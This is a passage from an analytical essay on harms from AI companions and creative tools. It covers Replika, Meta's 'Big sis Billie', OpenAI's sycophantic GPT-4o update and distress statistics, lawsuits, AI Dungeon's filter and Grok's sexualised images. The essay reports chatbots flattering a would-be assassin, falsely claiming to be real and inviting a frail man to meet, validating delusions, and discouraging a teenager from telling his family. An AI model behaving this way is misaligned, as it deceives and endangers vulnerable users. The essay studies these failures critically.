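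The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. He formed the plan early in 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar, and bought the crossbow on 9 November, before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that Chail was not psychotic when he formed the plan. He became psychotic gradually, from September at the earliest, and by Christmas had lost touch with reality. He believed that he was communicating with an angel through the app and would join it after his death.

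Two psychiatrists disagreed about the diagnosis, but both thought the chatbot might have made matters worse. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail at Broadmoor high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic. He said a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail had been psychotic but said the app's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard made no finding about how much the chatbot had contributed.

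The chatbot may also have helped stop the attack. On 11 December it had told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody and a further five on licence, and ordered that he stay at Broadmoor until he had received the treatment he needed.

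Few of the chatbot's replies would look dangerous on their own. "It's alright to go earlier than planned" is a good answer to someone asking about a dentist appointment. Most people who ask a companion whether they are mad probably want, and deserve, to hear that they are not. The same kind of warmth seems to have made Jessie's users feel heard, but here a chatbot offered it to a man planning a murder. This is an example of what AI researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' own good. A companion could presumably be warm and still object to an assassination, but a developer who judges it by how well it comforts typical users would not find out whether it does.

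Telling Chail he was talking to a machine did not help much either. On 18 December he asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, and the chatbot replied that it was "a robot through and through", but the next day it told him their love was real.

### Thongbue Wongbandue and Big sis Billie

In the autumn of 2023, Meta launched Billie, a chatbot presented as a supportive older sister and using the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta withdrew its celebrity personas within a year but kept a variant, "Big sis Billie", on Facebook Messenger. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters article, tells the story of one man who talked to it, using the chat transcript and interviews with his family.

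Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey. He had never fully regained his mental focus after a stroke, he had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening. His first message to the chatbot was the letter "T", apparently a typo. The chatbot flirted with him from then on, although he never asked for romance. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. It suggested meeting in person, and when he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it said it was, then gave him a New York address and a door code.

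On 25 March 2025 he set out to catch a train. His wife had hidden his phone, his daughter had tried to talk him out of going, and his son had called the police, who said they could not stop him. Hurrying in the dark with a suitcase, he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

He would have had no reason to make this journey without the chatbot's invitation, although the chatbot did not cause the fall itself and a man in his condition might have fallen on any evening walk. His daughter thinks he would probably have stayed home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. The chat opened with a notice that an AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared under the persona's name, but a blue tick, Meta's sign that a profile is authentic, remained beside the profile picture.

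The dangerous replies in this case were common. Horwitz reported that four months after the death, Big sis Billie and other Meta personas still routinely offered themselves to a Reuters reporter as love interests. They often proposed meeting in person, unprompted, and told the reporter they were real. Most adults would laugh at this or play along. In this rare case, such replies reached someone who believed them and was too frail to make the trip safely.

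Suppose a persona invites one user in ten to meet it, and one invited user in a million sets out and comes to serious harm. The chance of serious harm per user is

0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million, so a service with 100 million users should expect ten such cases. These rates are hypothetical. But they show how a tester could see the dangerous reply within an hour and still never meet anyone it had hurt. More testing would not help unless the tester also recognised the reply as a failure.

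### Meta's content rules

Meta's rules gave testers little reason to do so. Reuters obtained "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. The standards did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

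The document explicitly said that a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", and it gave sample lines, but it forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also allowed false medical information, including the claim that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals, on the grounds that no policy required information to be accurate. It cautioned that permitted outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

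Elsewhere in the same document, Meta banned some outputs outright. A chatbot could write a false story about the health of a living British royal if it added a disclaimer. When asked for naked pictures of Taylor Swift, however, it had to refuse or draw something else, such as the singer holding an enormous fish. Meta's staff had therefore separated falsehoods they could tolerate from harms they could not, but had wrongly classed romantic talk with children as acceptable.

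A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was authentic. He said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. He also said Meta's policies already prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Meta said it was still revising the document and would not share the new version. It had not changed the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. It declined to comment on Wongbandue's death or to explain why its chatbots could claim to be real.

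Stone's explanation is hard to reconcile with the list of people who approved the document, though reviewers could have missed a few bad examples in 200 pages. Two current or former employees who had worked on Meta's AI products told Reuters that in 2024 the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, scolded managers for launching companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

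A deployment is low-stakes only if developers correct failures quickly, and they won't correct a reply that their own rules allow. People grading the model's answers will pass the reply, and retraining may make it more common. The harm then continues until somebody changes the rule. Meta removed the passages about children from its rules only after journalists asked about them.

### Distress when a companion changes

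Correcting a companion can also hurt its users. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. Luka strengthened Replika's age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide. Companions that used to join in now answered "let's change the subject". Some users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of Replika forums on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

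Other users had objected to the sexual content itself. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika's app reviews, quotes people who received unwanted sexual images or advances, including some who had come to the app for mental health support. Some accused the company of using sexual content to sell subscriptions. Reviews can't show how common this was, but they do show that a feature that mattered a great deal to some users drove others away.

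De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Before the change, there were 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day. Afterwards, there were 141 negative and 60 positive posts a day. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13 per cent of posts) to 63 (0.65 per cent). The share of negative posts did not rise in the same way in early 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

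The mental health figures are small and rough. The researchers found those posts by searching for phrases such as "I want to die", which people also use loosely. When they read 100 posts about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly described a struggle with mental health, though 32 blamed it on changes to the companion. People who post on a Replika forum are also probably more attached to the app than most users. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation.

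In a follow-up experiment, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update to their companion. Some imagined that it had made the companion cold and uninterested in them, and others imagined that it had changed nothing. Among users who were not offered the old version back, those who imagined a cold companion rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those who imagined no change. In another experiment, users rated their mourning at 40 after imagining an improvement that made their companion capable of loving hundreds of other people at once. Both experiments measured what people expected to feel, which may differ from what they would feel after a real update.

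Unlike a bad reply, which reaches one user, an update reaches everybody at about the same time. If one user in 10,000 fell into a crisis on losing a companion (again, a hypothetical rate), an app with 2.5 million active users would have 250 crises at once. The problem extends beyond Replika. OpenAI's users also protested when it retired GPT-4o, and Character.AI's remaining users could lose their companions if its sale fell through and the platform closed.

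On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users who had signed up before February restore their old companions. In the experiment with the cold companion, a similar offer lowered mourning from 51 points to 39. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that companies do better to avoid such changes in the first place, but a company can't always do that when it has to stop the behaviour its users love. Luka might have been able to, because Italy's complaint was about minors and stronger age checks might have answered it without changing adults' companions.

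## ChatGPT as a confidant: small percentages of very many users

The app Replika once ran on OpenAI's models. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes an argument about Replika among OpenAI's staff in 2020, before the company released ChatGPT in late 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, asked OpenAI's model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes replied with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

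ChatGPT was a general assistant that people used for search, coding and writing. Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy, and it tested their answers to questions about suicide. But the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

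Meanwhile, OpenAI made ChatGPT more like a friend by giving it a memory and a warmer manner, and managers watched how many people returned each day or week. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not aim to hold people's attention, but did track whether they came back, as a sign that the product was useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure for most users, but someone who can't stop returning raises the figure as much as a satisfied user does.

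OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT as a companion, so it had not reviewed the product for that use. By May 2025 the company had acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### The trial with MIT

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment in autumn 2024, with the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The team randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic or a set impersonal one, which made nine groups of about 109 people.

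On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more emotionally and used it more compulsively, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also sorted the same participants into tenths by total use. The heaviest users had statistically significant falls in socialising and rises in emotional dependence and compulsive use.

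The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so this part of the trial can't show that heavy use caused the harm. People who socialised less at the start also later used ChatGPT slightly more. The correlation between total use and change in socialising was −0.217, so differences in use account for about 5 per cent of the variation.

The study randomly assigned people to use voice or text. For a given amount of daily use, people with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded with longer use. People with the engaging voice also spent more time with the chatbot, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so adjusting for daily use leaves out any effect the voice had by keeping them talking longer.

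The trial also included few, if any, of the kind of people OpenAI later worried about. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, whereas the Times found people who had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61 per cent did not complete the study, and people in crisis were presumably more likely to drop out.

Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice feature rarely or never showed a given emotional sign, such as seeking support or affection. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth of these users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers warned that a platform-wide average might not reveal effects on so small a group.

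One idea from the study was to suggest a break to people in very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The criticism of the study was fair, but a break reminder takes little effort to add, and waiting for a better trial also put users at risk.

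### The April 2025 update

OpenAI published the trial in March 2025. A month later it released a version of GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened.

During training, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

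Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one. Users liked one candidate, known internally as HH, and came back to it more often.

In the last check, which was informal, staff who specialised in the model's behaviour talked to HH, and some said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The company's managers chose to rely on good numbers over a few colleagues' impressions.

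The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, the chatbot said the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

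The correction was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At one conversation per user per week, that is over 200 million conversations in three days. The flattery was also unusually easy to notice, because it was common and funny. A user may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that confirms their delusion. That dangerous reply would then count as a success, so more ratings of the same kind would not have revealed the problem.

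The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included this one, had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. After the rollback, hundreds of millions of people still had a chatbot that was sycophantic, though less so than the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

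Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Reporters find the people who come forward or whose families do, so the count is weak evidence of how common such crises are.

### Long conversations and the replacement of GPT-4o

Besides the problem of flattery, ChatGPT had safeguards that worked less reliably in long exchanges than in short ones, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent. The software that blocks dangerous replies also sometimes underestimated their severity.

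A single failure rate, ε, is misleading for a model like this. Suppose 99 per cent of conversations are short and fail once in a million, while 1 per cent are long and fail once in a thousand. The overall rate is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. The long conversations cause 91 per cent of all failures, and a developer who tested only short ones would underestimate the overall rate elevenfold. These figures are hypothetical, but the people who have the longest conversations are probably also among the loneliest and most dependent, and thus the least able to shrug off a bad reply.

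That same month, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. The new model's replies were less flattering and challenged delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, but said it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

Many users hated the change. Some told OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, much as Replika's users had in 2023. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* (2025), the backlash led OpenAI to partly restore the previous model within 24 hours. In October Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI let customers choose a friendlier personality. The same month Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting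 with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI has kept working on long conversations. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's tests of suicide and self-harm cases, safe responses improved by 50 per cent within long conversations and 39 per cent across separate ones. OpenAI did not give the earlier rates, so it is unclear how many unsafe responses remain.

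### Counting users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, gave the company's first estimates of how many users showed signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even very small percentages meant large numbers of people.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
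|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%* |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

*This figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people twice. ChatGPT has since grown to 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion by September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At a billion users, the same percentages would give 700,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning. But the percentages describe users in 2025, and OpenAI warned then that they might change materially as its methods improved.

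These estimates are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose 400,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of everybody else will flag 360,000 people correctly and about 400,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. The estimates can also leave out real cases, since some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

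The estimates count distressed users, not harmful replies. Someone who describes a suicide plan is counted whether ChatGPT answers kindly and gives a hotline number or encourages the plan. Many of the 1.2 million may have told no one else, and ChatGPT may have helped them.

OpenAI reported that on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent. The remaining 9 per cent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users got a bad answer each week, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to make the model fail. A bad answer here also means any reply that did not fully meet the standards, which covers much more than encouraging suicide. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

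OpenAI estimated that its changes had cut the rate of substandard replies in real conversations about suicide by 65 per cent, but it didn't publish the rate itself. If one reply in 100 had fallen short before, about one in 285 would afterwards. Assuming one reply a week in such conversations for each of the 1.2 million users, about 4,200 replies a week would still fall short. If the original rate was one in 10,000, the number would be 42. The unpublished rate matters more for judging the danger than any percentage in the table.

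Outside testers have found improvement since then. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of AI systems released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes handled role-play and creative writing about suicide poorly, and these are the kinds of request that need the least care according to the low-stakes argument.

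People in danger may also get no help even after they are identified. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the small team that reads alarming ChatGPT messages can't keep up. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that include alerts for parents whose children may be planning to harm themselves. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these alerts had not worked properly.

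### Base rates and causation

Any large population includes many people in crisis, whatever software they use. Finding out whether ChatGPT's users are unusually likely to be in crisis would require comparing them with similar people who don't use it. That comparison is difficult because surveys tend to ask about a whole year, while OpenAI counted a single week.

Suppose that 1 per cent of adults make a suicide plan at some point in a year, and that each remains at risk for eight weeks. The share at risk in any one week is

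0.01 × 8/52 ≈ 0.0015,

or 0.15 per cent, the same as OpenAI's figure. On these assumptions, ChatGPT's users would look entirely ordinary if everyone at risk told the chatbot. If only one in ten told it, the expected figure would be 0.015 per cent, and OpenAI's would be ten times too high to be ordinary. Both the 1 per cent and the eight weeks are made up for the example, but changing them only moves the answer around. Without knowing how many people confide in a chatbot, nobody can say whether 0.15 per cent is high or low.

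Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk of psychosis and mania. They pointed to studies suggesting that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking, which would be 40 million to 120 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users. This range is a rough count of the people whose delusional thinking a flattering chatbot might worsen. It measures something different from OpenAI's 560,000, since most people prone to delusional thinking presumably show no sign of psychosis in a given week.

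Even an unusually high rate would not show that ChatGPT was the cause, because troubled people may seek it out for being free, private and available at any hour. The figures also date from after August 2025, when GPT-5 had replaced the more sycophantic model, so they don't cover what happened in spring 2025.

A randomised comparison could show whether signs of crisis are more common among people who get one version of the model than among those who get another. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group would need about 34,000 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 0.07 per cent, and about 2.4 million for the same chance of detecting a rise of a tenth. Few researchers could recruit that many people, but OpenAI already runs A/B tests and could make the comparison within its own user base. In the MIT trial, at a rate of 0.07 per cent, the expected number of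 affected people among all 981 participants would be less than one.

Such an experiment would have ethical and practical problems. Phang and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, think users should opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, but the people most at risk may not volunteer. Researchers would also need to measure something outside the chat, such as hospital admissions, because people might confide less in a colder model, which would lower the count of distressed users even if no one were better off.

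### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. According to the Times, he began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. It sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, shortly before he died that April, gave him practical instructions. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that the chatbot had worked as designed when it validated whatever he said, including his most self-destructive thoughts.

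OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025 and more than 20 lawsuits over harm to users by June 2026, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs include a Canadian mother whose daughter died by suicide. Another plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A California court has combined many of the cases into a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

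One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, alleges that ChatGPT steered him towards philosophy without being asked and persuaded him over several months that life was suffering and death would free him. It says he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. His father told KQED that "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

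If this account is right, a filter that looks for explicit suicidal planning could have missed most of the danger. But many clever teenagers read gloomy philosophy and come to no harm. The police found no other cause, but that doesn't prove the chatbot was the cause.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous and played a part in mass shootings and in users' suicides, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. That month several other states subpoenaed the company over user safety, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

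On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main allegation is that OpenAI claimed without basis, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states give examples of ChatGPT assisting with violence or suicide, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of using sycophancy to make people dependent on the product and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

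Months before any state sued, OpenAI asked people in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to reserve judgement on the families' cases, saying that the cases are complex and that the first court filings often leave out important circumstances. That request is fair, since a complaint contains only what one side has chosen to quote. OpenAI also said that it would keep improving how ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards real-world help. As with Character.AI, no court had found OpenAI liable for a death or injury by late October 2026.

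OpenAI's estimates could help either side. They show that the company has known since October 2025 at the latest that about a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about ending their lives. They also mean that some users would die by suicide soon after talking to ChatGPT even if every reply were perfect, so a family can't rely on timing alone and has to show what the replies contributed to the death.

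## AI Dungeon and Grok: creative tools that produced sexual content involving children and real people

Two popular creative products, AI Dungeon for text and Grok for images, have produced sexual content involving minors. Some outputs of creative tools do harm regardless of what anyone does afterwards, and a sexual image of a real child is the clearest example. That harm is easier to establish than a chatbot's contribution to a death.

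### AI Dungeon

The Utah start-up Latitude launched AI Dungeon, a text adventure inspired by Dungeons & Dragons, in December 2019. Players typed what their characters did or said, and a language model from OpenAI wrote the next part of the story. Utah Business' *Latitude Games’ AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that a hundred thousand people played in the first week, and that six weeks later the game had over a million players and six million stories. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports that OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a more powerful model in summer 2020 and used the game in its marketing.

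Almost any output seemed acceptable. If the model gave a dead wizard a speaking part, the story just got stranger.

The model could write in many styles because it had learnt the statistical patterns of billions of words from the web, including parts unsuitable for minors, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of Simonite's article. It continued whatever text it received, so a player who steered a story towards abuse would tend to get more of the same. Latitude's staff had already banned players they caught doing this. The model could presumably also produce such content when the player didn't intend it, for example by giving a character in a romantic scene a minor's age. Screen Rant (2021) reported that some players were seeing highly inappropriate content, but not how often they had steered the story towards it.

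In April 2021, Latitude added a filter after OpenAI found sexual text involving minors. According to Latitude's *OpenAI and Filters*, OpenAI had changed its content policy to prohibit depictions of the sexual exploitation of children, and Latitude agreed with the change. OpenAI, Latitude's only supplier of language models, gave it a choice between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's. OpenAI's filters also blocked sex and fantasy violence, which are common in adventure games. Latitude built its own in a rush, believing that OpenAI might otherwise shut the game down.

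Players soon found that the filter also blocked innocent text, such as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", according to TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* (2021). A simple filter can detect an age below 18 but can't reliably determine whether it is the age of a child or a computer. Latitude had also promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity, so the filter had to separate sexual stories about adults from those about minors, which is much harder than blocking all sexual content.

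Even a fairly accurate filter would have raised many false alarms, as OpenAI's later search for rare signs of psychosis did. If one story in 10,000 broke the rule (a hypothetical rate), a filter that caught 95 per cent of violations and flagged 1 per cent of the other stories would raise about 100 false alarms for every violation it caught.

Players also complained that moderators were reading flagged stories, including private ones, as Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported. The filter's errors made this complaint more serious, because a stray number in a private story about consenting adults could lead to a stranger reading it. Latitude admitted that it had not told players about the filter in advance. The game's rating in the Google Play store, once as high as 4.8 out of 5, fell to 2.6.

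Sam Altman of OpenAI told WIRED that some content moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one". He was right that banning sexual stories about children was an easy decision, since few players were demanding them. Players were angry about how Latitude enforced the ban.

According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Latitude and OpenAI agreed in August 2021 to send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models instead of blocking them. Players could then write about sex and violence that OpenAI disallowed, but Latitude still banned content involving children.

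Latitude later changed what its filter checked. Its *Playing AI Dungeon* describes a system that generates several replies to each input and shows the player one that passes the filter, or an error message if none does. The company encrypts stories, says it never moderates unpublished ones, and doesn't penalise players when the filter catches something.

The filter's mistakes disrupt play less under this system. If the filter wrongly rejects one harmless reply in ten, a game that generates one reply per turn will interrupt players about once every ten turns, while a game that generates three will interrupt them about once every thousand, provided the mistakes are independent. They won't be fully independent, because a harmless phrase such as "8-year-old laptop" may trigger the filter in all three replies. Redwood Research's experiment on removing injuries from stories also discarded suspect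 text and tried again.

With the new system, Latitude gave up its most direct way of finding out what the filter misses. If no human reads private stories, the company can test the filter on stories its own staff write, but it can't check a random sample of what players receive. Giving that up was probably the right choice for private fiction about invented people, but it would be harder to defend for a tool that edits photographs of real people.

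### Grok's image editor

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence. The chatbot has an account on X, the social network Musk also controls. In late 2025, anyone on X could ask Grok to alter a photograph someone else had posted, and Grok would post the result publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) reports in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* that use of the image tool rose sharply on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced that users could edit any picture on X with one click. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users made large numbers of requests to undress women and children. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million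 Grok images in the nine days after that post, up from 311,762 in the nine days before it.

X first responded by warning users. At the start of January, its safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the site had just had the highest engagement in its history. Bier didn't mention the images, and other events may have contributed to the traffic, but the company would have seen no reason in that figure to intervene.

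On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited Grok's image tool to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The account then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but it still edited pictures to show women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

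The restrictions therefore dealt mainly with public display. They would have helped a woman whose colleagues could see the altered picture under her own post, but not one whose ex-boyfriend used the app and sent the picture round himself. In June 2026 WIRED still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, as Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reported. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

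Stricter limits might be expensive for the company. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covered a report that sexual and other "not safe for work" uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic. Most of that use may be legal and consensual, but a filter strict enough to stop the rest would probably block some of it too.

### Estimating three million images

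The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
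| Images examined | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, posted 1 to 7 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

The two totals differ partly because the Times counted only women and deliberately estimated low. Their agreement on scale matters because the Center campaigns against online hate and Musk sued it in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

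The Center's researchers found 12,995 sexualised images in their sample, of which 101 appeared to show children, and scaled both numbers up to the full 4.6 million. The children's figure rests on few images, so chance affects it more. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the share of images that appeared to show children is

0.00505 ± 1.96 × √(0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0051 ± 0.0010,

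which gives between about 19,000 and 28,000 images. The same formula puts the overall total between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

That second range is too narrow because it covers only sampling error, not the mistakes of the AI tool that sorted the images. The tool had an F1 score of 95 per cent. F1 is a kind of average of precision (the share of flagged images that really were sexualised) and recall (the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged). Multiplying the total by precision and dividing by recall corrects for the tool's errors. An F1 score of 95 per cent could mean perfect precision and 90.5 per cent recall, or the reverse, so the true total could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 3.3 million. For the children's figure, people checked the images and counted only those who were clearly under 18. Errors in that check probably make the estimate too low, because it would leave out many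 older teenagers.

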